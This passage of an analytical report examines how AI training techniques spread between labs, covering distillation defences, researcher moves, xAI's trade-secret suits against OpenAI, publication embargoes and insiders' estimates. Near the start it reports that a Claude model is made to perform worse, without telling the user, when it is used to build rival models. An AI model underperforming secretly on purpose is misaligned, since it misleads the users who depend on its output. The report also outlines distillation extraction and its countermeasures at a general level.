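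### Whether countermeasures have slowed followers

Labs try to limit what rivals can learn by hiding the chain of thought or showing only a summary, using automatic classifiers to spot extraction attempts, closing accounts, and sharing warning signs with each other. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes Anthropic's June announcement that Claude Fable 5 would become less effective, without notice to the user, when used to develop competing models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Rivals who study the model under those conditions can't be sure they are seeing its normal behaviour.

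The labs report that their defenses have large effects. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that new methods cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, reports that simulated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies made these measurements themselves, and Anthropic calls its evidence early.

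A cut of that size may still leave a distiller with plenty of data. If a lab had been collecting 100 billion tokens, a 90% cut would leave 10 billion, more than twice what DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1. A 99% cut would leave 1 billion. But those models were much smaller than today's leading models, which presumably need more.

OpenAI also tested how much a teacher model's hidden reasoning helps its students. Its researchers trained some copies of a pretrained model on the teacher's exact reasoning and others on what an ordinary user sees: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools. On cybersecurity tasks, the students with the exact reasoning generally did better at first. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), after further training they led only at the largest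 amount of computation tested, and the other students did better with less. Hiding the reasoning may therefore matter less against labs that can do their own reinforcement learning, as most of the leading followers can. However, the study covers only cybersecurity, and OpenAI still concluded that protecting the reasoning could limit the transfer of cyber abilities.

The best evidence of an actual delay is a Reuters report from late November 2026. Unnamed sources said that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. But GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, so it would have been harder to train in any case. New American limits on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November and may push the release into 2027.

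Followers can also switch to a different teacher model. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relays a report that both labs turned to OpenAI's model after Anthropic tightened its defences, but notes that no public technical evidence confirms it. Moonshot has since also begun using Google's and Meta's models, according to GSMinfo's *Ограничения США и защита OpenAI и Anthropic затормозили разработку ИИ-моделей в Китае*, a Russian-language summary of the Reuters report. One company's defences are therefore much less effective if another company's comparable model is easier to copy.

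The newest safeguards have probably slowed some followers a little, but they are only weeks or months old and arrived alongside the chip restrictions. Hiding chains of thought is an older safeguard, and it didn't stop the reasoning-model technique from spreading. Four other labs on the panel released reasoning models within about four months of o1-preview, and anyone has been able to read and train on R1's reasoning since January 2025.

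The countermeasures make it harder to use capability gaps as a measure of how fast techniques spread. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that Chinese models, recently three to six months behind, could fall up to nine months behind if the restrictions remain effective. If the gap widens because Chinese labs have lost access to rivals' answers, it will have done so even though techniques are spreading as quickly as before.

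## Employee moves and trade-secret cases

Hiring a rival's developer can give a lab the rival's technique, which training on the rival's answers doesn't provide. The lab may learn the technique within days, but it still has to train its own model to gain any ability from it.

### What a researcher takes along

Researchers who change jobs can leave every file behind and still remember what they learned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not recognise which parts of their knowledge are proprietary. Drawing on remarks from the experts they consulted, they also note that people can share an insight in a 30-minute call, and that knowing what doesn't work is important.

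Knowing what failed can save a lab a lot of compute. Suppose a lab has 20 promising ideas for its next model, each requiring the same compute to test, and only 3 of them work. On its own, the lab has to test all 20. A new colleague who remembers the results of the same tests elsewhere can point to the 3, so the lab only has to check that they work in its own system, which saves 85% of the compute. Papers mostly report successes, so a lab is more likely to hear about failures from a person.

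Researchers also remember training settings. Someone who had worked on R1, for example, could have told a new employer in one sentence that the model was trained with an unusually high clipping limit.

A researcher's memory is a limited source, though. Someone who worked on training data may know little about the architecture, and settings that suit one lab's software may not suit another's. Researchers also stop learning about a lab's methods when they leave, while their former colleagues keep developing them.

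### How many people move

Labs don't publish figures on who joins and leaves, so the available counts come from outside firms. One is SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose software tracks more than 650 million people's careers, and another is Zeki, whose data Fortune (2026) reported in August. A third firm, Keenable, publishes *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025*, an automatically compiled list of moves reported in the press. The SignalFire ratios in the table come from Fortune (2025).

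| Source | What it covers | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| SignalFire | Engineers, 2025 | 8 moves from OpenAI to Anthropic for every 1 in the other direction, and almost 11 to 1 for Google DeepMind |
| SignalFire | Staff hired in the previous two years | Anthropic kept 80%, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67% |
| Zeki | New employers of DeepMind's former researchers and advanced engineers, year to August 2026 | Anthropic 25%, Meta 21%, OpenAI 14% |
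| Zeki | Hires for each departure | DeepMind: 12 in spring 2023, 2 in summer 2026. In 2025, Meta had 3, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22 |
| Keenable | Reported moves among seven American labs, January 2025 to August 2026 | 50 moves, 26 of them to Meta |

According to Zeki's figures, 60% of the people who left DeepMind went to just three rivals. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, found that Google was the largest source of recruits for both Anthropic and OpenAI, followed by Meta. Staff moves therefore connect most of the American labs on the panel, and Anthropic gains the most from them.

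These figures are all imprecise. If SignalFire's ratios compare numbers of people, they partly reflect the size of the companies. When a lab with 4,000 employees and a lab with 1,000 each lose 1% of their staff to the other, the ratio is 4 to 1, even though employees at both are equally likely to move. Zeki's measure for DeepMind falls when hiring slows, even if departures don't rise. It also starts in the quarter when Google merged its Brain research team into DeepMind, so the first figure is too high if Zeki counted any transfers as hires.

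Press reports mostly cover famous people, and even their moves are hard to count. Another edition of Keenable's list covers the same labs and nearly the same dates but has 41 moves instead of 50. It lists 13 arrivals at Meta in June 2025, while the first edition lists only 11 moves that month among all seven labs. In both editions, more than half of the people who moved went to Meta.

No count of employee moves includes what the employees had worked on. Ten engineers who ran a lab's website look the same in career data as ten who trained its reasoning models, but only the second group could bring a rival a new training method.

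### Anthropic's former OpenAI staff

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Two of them, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, had co-written the 2017 paper that RLHF grew out of, and Brown was also the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. Much of what the founders knew was therefore already public. They left before OpenAI trained GPT-4, so they didn't know first-hand how it was trained.

Anthropic had no earlier model to improve on, so it is most useful to compare it with other new labs. It released its first public model, Claude, in March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4. By June 2024 at the latest, it had a model that beat GPT-4 on the ECI. The first Chinese model to do so came out in May 2024. According to Fortune (2026), Chinese labs don't compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind for researchers. Experience at OpenAI may well have helped Anthropic get started, but labs without that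 experience reached GPT-4's level at about the same time and probably with less money.

Reasoning-model training is a better test, because OpenAI kept its method private while Anthropic was recruiting from OpenAI. If recruits had brought the method with them, we would expect Anthropic to be among the first followers. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, after DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and Moonshot.

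Recruits may still have carried the method to Anthropic, which may have had a reasoning model long before it released one, especially if the rumour that it rebuilt the method in two weeks is true. They may also have worked on other projects, or known about the method but failed to persuade their new colleagues that it would work at scale. The case does show that a lab can hire heavily from the inventor of a technique and still release its own version later than labs that did not.

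### Thinking Machines and the return to OpenAI

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in early 2025 with several former colleagues. One of them, Barret Zoph, had co-written *Switch Transformers* at Google and then led post-training research at OpenAI. He left OpenAI in September 2024, about two weeks after it released o1-preview. The start-up raised about $2 billion in July 2025.

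In January 2026, Zoph and two other former OpenAI researchers, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI. Fortune reported that a fourth researcher, Lia Guy, was going there too, and described the departures as a sign of how hard it is for new labs to compete with established ones. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* counts six researchers lost to four labs.

By then, Thinking Machines had released a service for fine-tuning other developers' open-weight models but no large language model of its own. A year is not long for a new company, but having plenty of money and staff who knew how to build a frontier model was not enough to produce one quickly. This case doesn't show whether their knowledge would have improved an existing lab's models.

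An effect at OpenAI is no easier to see. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex about three weeks after the researchers returned, too soon for them to have made much difference. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 followed by April, but OpenAI was already releasing models at short intervals before they returned. Zoph had also been away for nearly 16 months, and OpenAI's methods had changed in that time. He could tell OpenAI what a smaller company had tried, but probably little about what OpenAI's main rivals were doing.

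### Meta between Llama 4 and Muse Spark

Meta is the clearest case of a lab hiring many people from its rivals and then releasing a much better model. After Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025, Meta set up a superintelligence unit and recruited aggressively for it. In Keenable's longer list, 14 of the 26 arrivals came from OpenAI and 10 from DeepMind, mostly in June and July. They included Shengjia Zhao, who had helped build ChatGPT and GPT-4 and became the unit's chief scientist. OpenAI paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million to keep its remaining staff, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* (2026).

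Meta's next main model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, about nine months after most of the hires. Llama 4 had scored below OpenAI's o1 on the ECI, so it was at least four months behind the frontier when it was released, and probably more. Muse Spark was about two months behind.

The hires arrived before the improvement and had worked on the kinds of model that Meta lacked, so they probably contributed. But in the same period Meta also bought a large stake in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the new unit. It also had a year to apply published methods, including the reasoning training that Llama 4 lacked, so it could have improved a lot without any secret from OpenAI.

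Moonshot and Alibaba both passed GPT-5's score 12 days after Meta did, with far less money and without a hiring drive on this scale. Their models scored lower than Meta's Muse Spark. The hires may explain the difference, but so could better data and more chips.

When employees move between labs, the new employer can gain knowledge without the old one losing it, which matters for measuring spread. OpenAI lost more people to Meta than any other lab did, yet it released GPT-5 in August 2025 and led the ECI until November. OpenAI mainly lost the work those people would have done, and perhaps some exclusivity.

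### Noncompetes and paid leave

A noncompete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, doesn't enforce these clauses, and since 2023 its ban has also covered agreements signed elsewhere. A researcher can therefore move directly from one lab to a competitor.

Britain allows reasonable noncompetes, and DeepMind is based in London. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025), DeepMind bars some departing staff from joining rivals for months, particularly those who worked on the Gemini models. Some senior researchers have to take a year of paid leave. Google replied that its contracts are in line with market standards and that it uses noncompetes selectively.

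Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, said that staff wrote to him every week in despair over the clauses. He was by then leading AI work at Microsoft and said that some of them were asking him for jobs, so he had an interest in weaker restrictions. But former employees told reporters much the same, and Google didn't deny using the clauses.

A year of leave is long compared with the time techniques have taken to spread. An OpenAI researcher who knew about the company's early reasoning work and resigned on 22 November 2023, the day Reuters reported on Q*, could have joined a rival that month under California law, almost ten months before o1-preview. With a year of leave, the researcher would have started in late November 2024. By then the secret would no longer have mattered, because o1-preview had been out for two months and DeepSeek had released its own reasoning model.

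Paid leave can't keep a technique inside a company whose staff work in several countries, though. Google also employs Gemini researchers in California, where they can join a rival at once. TechRepublic reports that some of DeepMind's British researchers have considered moving to California for this reason. The leave therefore probably delays some moves by up to a year but delays the spread of a widely known technique much less.

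### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

California law still protects trade secrets, so a lab that can't stop an employee from joining a rival can sue over any trade secrets the employee took. Schliep (2026) reports that companies are turning to such suits because other legal protections for AI technology are weak. xAI's case against OpenAI shows how hard these suits are to win.

According to xAI, eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. It alleged that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, took source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers. xAI sued Li first. The court temporarily barred him from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he had deleted its information, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

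In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff to obtain secrets. In its answer to the court, OpenAI (2025) denied improperly encouraging anyone to leave. xAI said the employees had communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had downloaded xAI material while negotiating their job offers.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secret case against OpenAI on 24 February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote (Courthouse News Service, *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft*, 2026). xAI had described what its employees did before joining OpenAI, but had not alleged that OpenAI told them to take files or that the files were used afterwards. Tishler's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) explains that some American states let a company argue that a former employee will inevitably use its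 secrets in a similar job. California rejects this argument because it would turn ordinary employment contracts into noncompetes. Possessing a secret isn't enough to support a claim there either.

Tishler, a trade-secrets litigator, also notes that xAI's early success in winning a court order hurt its later case. The order kept Li out of OpenAI, so xAI couldn't argue that OpenAI had used anything he knew as an employee.

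xAI filed a new version of its complaint in March, which focused on a presentation Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. It claimed that he had discussed information connected to Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that OpenAI wanted it because it was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and post-training. The judge dismissed this version on 15 June, and this time xAI couldn't amend it. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* reports her reasoning that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that treating such questions as evidence of theft would expose any of them to lawsuits. She also found no sign that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might be revealing secrets. OpenAI said that it never obtained any.

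The claim that OpenAI needed xAI's methods is plausible but weak. Grok 4 scored only slightly higher than OpenAI's o3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-5 passed Grok 4 a month later. That was probably too soon for anything a job candidate said that summer to have shaped GPT-5's training.

xAI gave notice in July that it would appeal, on the same day that OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs (Blumberg, *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*). The judge refused OpenAI's request on 30 September, finding that xAI's allegations had fallen short but weren't objectively specious (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*).

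No court has decided whether any of xAI's techniques reached OpenAI. The judge assumed that xAI's factual claims were true and asked only whether they would make OpenAI liable. If Li did describe xAI's training methods in his interview, knowledge would have passed between the two labs, but the ruling shows that xAI may have little legal remedy against OpenAI.

### Why use is hard to prove

A company that gets past the first stage of a trade-secret case still has to prove that its rival used what it took. Mondaq, a legal publisher, describes cases where outsiders could see signs of copying. In one, the software company Autodesk pointed to identical bugs in a competitor's program. In another, the self-driving company WeRide sued a competitor founded by its former chief executive. The competitor had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day. An expert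 testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently so quickly, and the judge ordered a preliminary injunction. The competitor had also placed its radar in the same unusual position as WeRide, which was the position WeRide's code required.

A language model shows fewer signs of this kind because training methods leave few traces in it. Even its developers can't link most of its abilities to particular training choices. Published weights would at least reveal the architecture, but the company xAI was suing keeps its main models closed.

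Speed is also unreliable evidence of theft in AI, because labs often rebuild each other's techniques quickly without stealing anything. DeepSeek released its reasoning preview slightly less than ten weeks after o1-preview, a shorter interval than the ten weeks in the WeRide case, but it had probably begun the work before o1-preview came out.

Better evidence is usually in the defendant's systems, but courts normally grant access to it only after a case survives a motion to dismiss, so plaintiffs may need the evidence in order to get access to it. In a separate case against OpenAI, however, Apple got access early. Apple alleges that former employees took confidential information about hardware, which OpenAI denies. Freedom Bunker's *Judge "Highly Likely" To Grant Apple Injunction* (2026), which relays reports by Bloomberg and Reuters, says that the judge gave Apple early access to some of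 OpenAI's digital files in October. The case concerns devices and suppliers, so it won't show how model-training techniques spread, but it may show what a court can learn from an AI company's internal files.

### Leaks through conversation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see conversation as a danger because many valuable insights can be stated briefly. DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 GB at one byte per parameter, so stealing it means getting a very large file past the company's security. But the idea behind GRPO, judging each answer against the average of its group, takes one sentence to explain. A thief could overhear it, photograph it on a whiteboard or get someone to describe it at a conference dinner.

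To find out how insights might leak, the RAND team held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, ten more contributed remotely, and the researchers also interviewed eight experts individually. The team listed 44 ways to steal an insight, 6 of them new compared with RAND's earlier study of model weights. Two of the six concern people's knowledge:

- Former employees may share what they know to advance their careers, for ideological reasons or by accident. The experts thought that even the weakest class of attacker could exploit this, meaning roughly one person with a few days and up to $1,000.
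- Elicitation means drawing out secrets through a friendly conversation in which the target doesn't notice the purpose. AI researchers may be easy targets, because their field values open discussion and the boundary between publishable and secret details is often unclear.

The experts rated how feasible each method was, not how often anyone used it. Most of them worked in security, and only one of the 20 had expertise in AI research, so they were well placed to judge how a secret could get out, but less so whether a rival lab could do anything useful with it. Their ratings also cover attackers of all kinds, including foreign governments, while most moves between labs are ordinary job changes. The study therefore gives good reason to think that people can spread compact ideas quickly, but no estimate of how quickly they do.

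The team's main recommendation is compartmentalisation, or dividing secrets among groups of staff so that nobody knows all of them. At the strictest level, staff could work in at most one of the most sensitive compartments, couldn't work remotely, and would face travel restrictions. Compartmentalisation would slow a lab's own work, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. The experts disagreed about whether the protection justified these drawbacks.

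### What OpenAI's staff could see

A Reuters investigation, published by The Indian Express in November 2026, suggests that OpenAI long had little of this kind of separation. Five people familiar with its practices said that it kept most of its code in one shared collection. Anyone with access to that code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

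OpenAI disputes part of this account. It says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate collections with strict controls, and that the shared code doesn't contain the model weights or the critical details of its models. OpenAI and one of the five people both said the company has restricted access to sensitive work. One source said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

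The five people are anonymous, and Reuters describes some of the critics as former employees who had complained to management without success, so they may be inclined to remember the worst. But their accounts agree, and OpenAI's reply does little to rebut their main claim about the shared code. At most, we can conclude that many engineers could see a good deal of OpenAI's technical work in the past. We can't tell whether that included the most valuable techniques, such as the early work on reasoning models.

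If OpenAI's staff had broad access to its research, those who left could have told new employers about much more than their own projects. That would make it harder to explain why no rival released a reasoning model before o1-preview, since staff were free to leave. Either the access was narrower than the sources suggest, or rivals heard about the work and didn't pursue it seriously.

Labs have also had security breaches and thefts. In 2023, a hacker took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI, which says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. In July 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached OpenAI's shared code, then told the company. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In October, the start-up Cathedral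 Systems said it had reached Anthropic's Slack channels, where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the data as business contacts and basic account records. Nobody has shown that another lab on the panel obtained a technique through any of these incidents.

The size and complexity of OpenAI's shared code may once have protected it, because a person would have needed weeks to find anything useful. AI agents can now search that much material quickly. In October, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recording device in a conference room. They say the engineer had used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' travel. Such a tool could also help a departing employee learn about projects they never worked on.

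## Publication rules and insiders' estimates since 2023

Before 2023, a lab could often learn how a rival had built its best model by reading published work. That became harder in March 2023, when OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's architecture. Other American labs have since restricted what their researchers can publish, while Chinese labs have continued to explain their models in detail. People who work in or close to the labs disagree about how much the drop in publishing matters.

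### How American labs cut back on papers

In 2023, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said in an interview that the company had been "wrong" to share its research. According to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, he thought that AI might become too powerful to give away and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years. Google was concerned that its papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT, so early that year it told researchers to publish findings only after Google had used them in its products.

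Albergotti (2024) reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that by February 2024 leading AI companies were asking employees to keep their advances secret and sometimes to stop publishing altogether. Meta was the only major exception. Anthropic said it still published all its safety research but held back findings on capabilities for competitive reasons. Daniel Zhang, who works on AI policy at Stanford, said that large companies still published many papers, but that these were less likely to explain how the most advanced models worked. Counting papers would therefore miss most of the change.

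In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the lab was holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before release. Researchers often also had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to release papers that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini look worse than other models. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Some papers never come out, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

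The head of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai told The Next Web (*DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025) that she couldn't imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. But DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 about seven months after showing its results in 2020, a slightly longer wait than the embargo requires. The embargo may mainly make such waits routine for papers that researchers would otherwise have published as soon as they were ready.

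### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, give the averages for the first three editions:

| Edition | Companies | Average score | How the researchers got their information |
|---|---|---|---|
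| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Company reports for 7, public sources for 6 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change in method, because companies disclosed new information in the reports they wrote for the index. The fall in 2025 is also partly due to changes in method. Wan and colleagues replaced many of the questions and made some harder. They also added four companies, which scored 32 (DeepSeek), 26 (Alibaba), 14 (xAI) and 14 (Midjourney). Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so roughly half of the 17-point fall comes from including them.

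The rest of the fall is harder to explain away. Five of the nine labs on the panel appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and all five scored lower the second time. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, an average of 18 points. In 2025, 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is a poor measure of whether a rival could rebuild a technique, because most of its questions concern training data, energy use, risks, customers and company policy. DeepSeek scored below the average of about 40 for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon, although anyone can download its weights and read how it trained R1. The section on basic model information, which covers size and architecture, is more useful. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Mistral scored zero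 in that section.

A separate Stanford report, the 2026 AI Index, found that the most advanced models were now the least transparent, according to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026).

### Detailed reports from Chinese labs

Despite their low scores, DeepSeek and Alibaba tell other engineers a lot. DeepSeek's reports on V3 and R1 include formulas, training settings and reward rules. Moonshot and Alibaba publish similar reports, often with model weights, as do companies outside the panel such as Zhipu AI, Meituan and Xiaomi.

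Buck points out that developers of open-weight models still hide the mix of data they train on, although he doesn't think this matters much. These developers otherwise disclose most of what an outsider would need to copy a technique.

As a result, ideas spread more easily from labs that publish to labs that don't. OpenAI can use DeepSeek's latent attention the week after publication, while DeepSeek has to infer or rediscover whatever OpenAI is doing. A closed American lab thus has access to every public innovation plus its own private ones, as Kokotajlo described. Public innovations would accumulate much more slowly if the Chinese labs also stopped publishing.

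### What a six-month embargo adds

How much an embargo delays rivals depends on whether they can learn the technique in another way. Let *p* be the month in which a lab would have published without an embargo, *e* the length of the embargo, and *c* the month in which rivals would have learned the technique through a product, a new employee or their own research. The extra delay is

min(*p* + *e*, *c*) − min(*p*, *c*).

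In the table, the lab would have published in month 4 after getting the technique to work.

| Other channel | Rivals learn it without an embargo | Rivals learn it with a six-month embargo | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | Month 2 | Month 2 | None |
| Month 7 | Month 4 | Month 7 | 3 months |
| None | Month 4 | Month 10 | 6 months |

If the lab bars the paper completely and the only other channel opens in month 24, the extra delay is 20 months. A ban can delay rivals much longer than an embargo, but only if they can't find or infer the technique themselves.

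Four rivals had released reasoning models by the day DeepSeek published its training method, so reasoning-model training resembles the first row of the table. FlashAttention, which outsiders can't detect in released weights, is closer to the last row.

An embargo also distorts measurements of spread. Suppose a rival needs five months to turn a technique into a released model, and the other channel opens in month 7. Without an embargo, the paper comes out in month 4 and the rival's model in month 9, five months later. With the embargo, the paper comes out in month 10 and the rival's model in month 12, two months later. Counting from the paper makes the spread look faster with the embargo, even though the rival's model comes out three months later than it would have without one.

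The DeepMind embargo hasn't kept Google ahead. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google's best models often ranked outside the top five on public leaderboards, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and some Chinese labs. It also discussed a prominent researcher's move from DeepMind to Anthropic. An embargo on papers can't prevent him from sharing what he knows. According to Fortune, Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines by August, and three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on the company's failure to prioritise coding. Google might have fallen further behind without the embargo, but its problems in 2026 seem to have had little to do with rivals reading its papers.

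Secrecy worked better in a case from nuclear physics that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes in Situational Awareness, a series of essays from June 2024. In 1940, Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of how many neutrons graphite absorbs. The next year, the German physicist Walther Bothe made an error in the same measurement and concluded that graphite wouldn't work in a reactor. He had no published figure to check his result against, and the German project pursued heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed the German bomb, though historians disagree about how decisive it was. The secret lasted because the Germans had no Allied reactor to study and weren't hiring Fermi's colleagues.

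### The Chinchilla results

AI labs are rarely completely isolated from each other. In March 2022, DeepMind published a study showing that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat the lab's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on about a fifth as much text, using a similar amount of compute.

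The usual summary of the result is that a developer should use about 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so with this ratio it equals 120 times the square of the number of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which required about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. The best use of the same compute would have been a model with about

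√(3.15 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 51 billion parameters,

trained on about a trillion tokens. GPT-3 was more than three times too large. Correcting the balance costs nothing extra, which makes this one of the most valuable techniques of the period.

According to Buck, people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew about these scaling laws before DeepMind published them. He doesn't say how they knew or for how long. They may well have worked them out themselves, since several of Anthropic's founders had helped write OpenAI's 2020 paper on how performance changes with scale. At least three labs therefore had the technique before it was public. A six-month embargo on the paper wouldn't have delayed OpenAI or Anthropic, though it could have delayed a lab that relied on the publication. Meta's LLaMA, released 11 months after the paper, used about 21 tokens per parameter, close to the published ratio.

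### Redwood Research's estimate of 2.5 months

In May 2026, Buck tried to estimate how much an AI company's employees know that outsiders don't. He imagined seeing everything he would know some months later from public sources and industry gossip. He then asked how many months ahead he would need to see for this to be as useful for helping AI go well as the access to private information that normally comes with a job at a frontier lab. His median guess was 2.5 months, similar to the median view of the lab employees he had asked. He didn't conduct a formal survey and said he would like someone to do one.

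He considered three kinds of information:

- **Safety work** was the most important. Employees know far more about how labs train models to behave well, for example how they shape a model's character.
- **Model capabilities** came next, because employees see new models before the public does. Buck thought this advantage had shrunk as labs released models sooner.
- **Algorithms and architecture** had historically mattered least. In his view, none of the publicly known architecture changes since OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, is important for understanding whether AI systems will share human goals.

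The 2.5-month figure is therefore not an estimate of how long techniques take to spread. Mixture-of-experts could halve a lab's costs without changing Buck's figure much, because a safety researcher would learn little from it. The estimate also averages over everything an employee learns. An OpenAI employee who knew about the company's early reasoning work in November 2023 was ten months ahead of the public on that subject, but had no such advance notice of Google's or Anthropic's discoveries.

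The figure also depends on how much a person already hears from lab researchers. Buck talks to them regularly, and some have told him things that sounded like leaks of important proprietary information. An outsider without those contacts would gain more from a job at a lab. Buck also often hears gossip about one company from friends at another. Rival labs can presumably hear such gossip too, so it may be one way techniques spread.

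Buck concludes that labs don't have much "secret sauce" and that important secrets are probably rarer now than when OpenAI was hiding its work on reasoning. His main evidence is that open-weight models are only a little behind closed ones despite having less compute and worse data. Distillation weakens this evidence because it could hide a larger gap in technique, as he acknowledges. His estimate also leaves out any secrets he hasn't heard about.

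### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Lab leaders seldom say how many months a technique stays exclusive. In February 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warned that without public computing resources, a few companies would end up with insights that are hard to publish. That December, Sam Altman said it is relatively easy to copy something that you know works. The two remarks are compatible, since Clark was concerned about academics and Altman about competitors, but neither gave a length of time.

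In June 2024, Aschenbrenner made a more specific forecast of "far more divergence ahead" between labs, between countries, and between closed and open models. He argued that open models were good at the time because labs had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier, including mixture-of-experts and the Chinchilla results. Since then, he said, the leading labs had stopped publishing, and nearly all frontier progress was happening inside them. He expected American labs to be years ahead by default, an advantage that could be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute.

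His figures are consistent with each other. He estimated that efficiency improves by about half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2-fold, a year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage equals two years of progress and a hundredfold advantage equals four.

He said this would hold only if the labs kept their secrets. He thought they were failing badly, with thousands of people able to see the most important ones, and predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. He still thought the labs could protect their secrets, because perhaps only dozens of people needed the details of any one breakthrough. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their advantage even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

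His main forecast had not come true by mid-2026, at least for released models. He expected labs to find the next major method in reinforcement learning, synthetic data or something similar, and he was right about reinforcement learning. But rivals released models using that method within months of o1-preview, and the average gap between open-weight and closed models was about four months in early 2026, not years. A tenfold American lead in technique would also be hard to reconcile with Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of its estimated compute. Together, the differences in technique and compute would have put Kimi K2.5 at more than a hundredfold disadvantage, and distillation is unlikely to have made up most of that.

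The public record gives little support to the idea that the lead didn't appear because secrets leaked, as Aschenbrenner had warned. DeepSeek had published GRPO four months before his essays, and nobody has shown that a lab on the panel obtained a technique by theft. He correctly predicted that American labs would publish less, but he didn't anticipate how much Chinese labs would publish.

His comparison with trading firms also has a weakness. A trading firm can profit from a strategy without selling it, whereas an AI lab usually sells access to a model whose abilities show rivals that the method works. If labs start using their best models only internally, the comparison will become more accurate.

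### Mansfield's survey of 1985

Economists studied how fast companies' secrets leak long before modern AI. In 1985, Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms showing that rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of what the new product or process was and how it worked generally leaked within about a year.

OpenAI's reasoning method took about as long to become public. Outsiders waited 10 months after the Reuters report on Q* for confirmation that the method worked, and 14 months for a published recipe. The similarity may be a coincidence, since this is only one case and OpenAI may have had the method before the report. Still, it suggests that a year of secrecy is ordinary in industry and that AI labs aren't unusually leaky.

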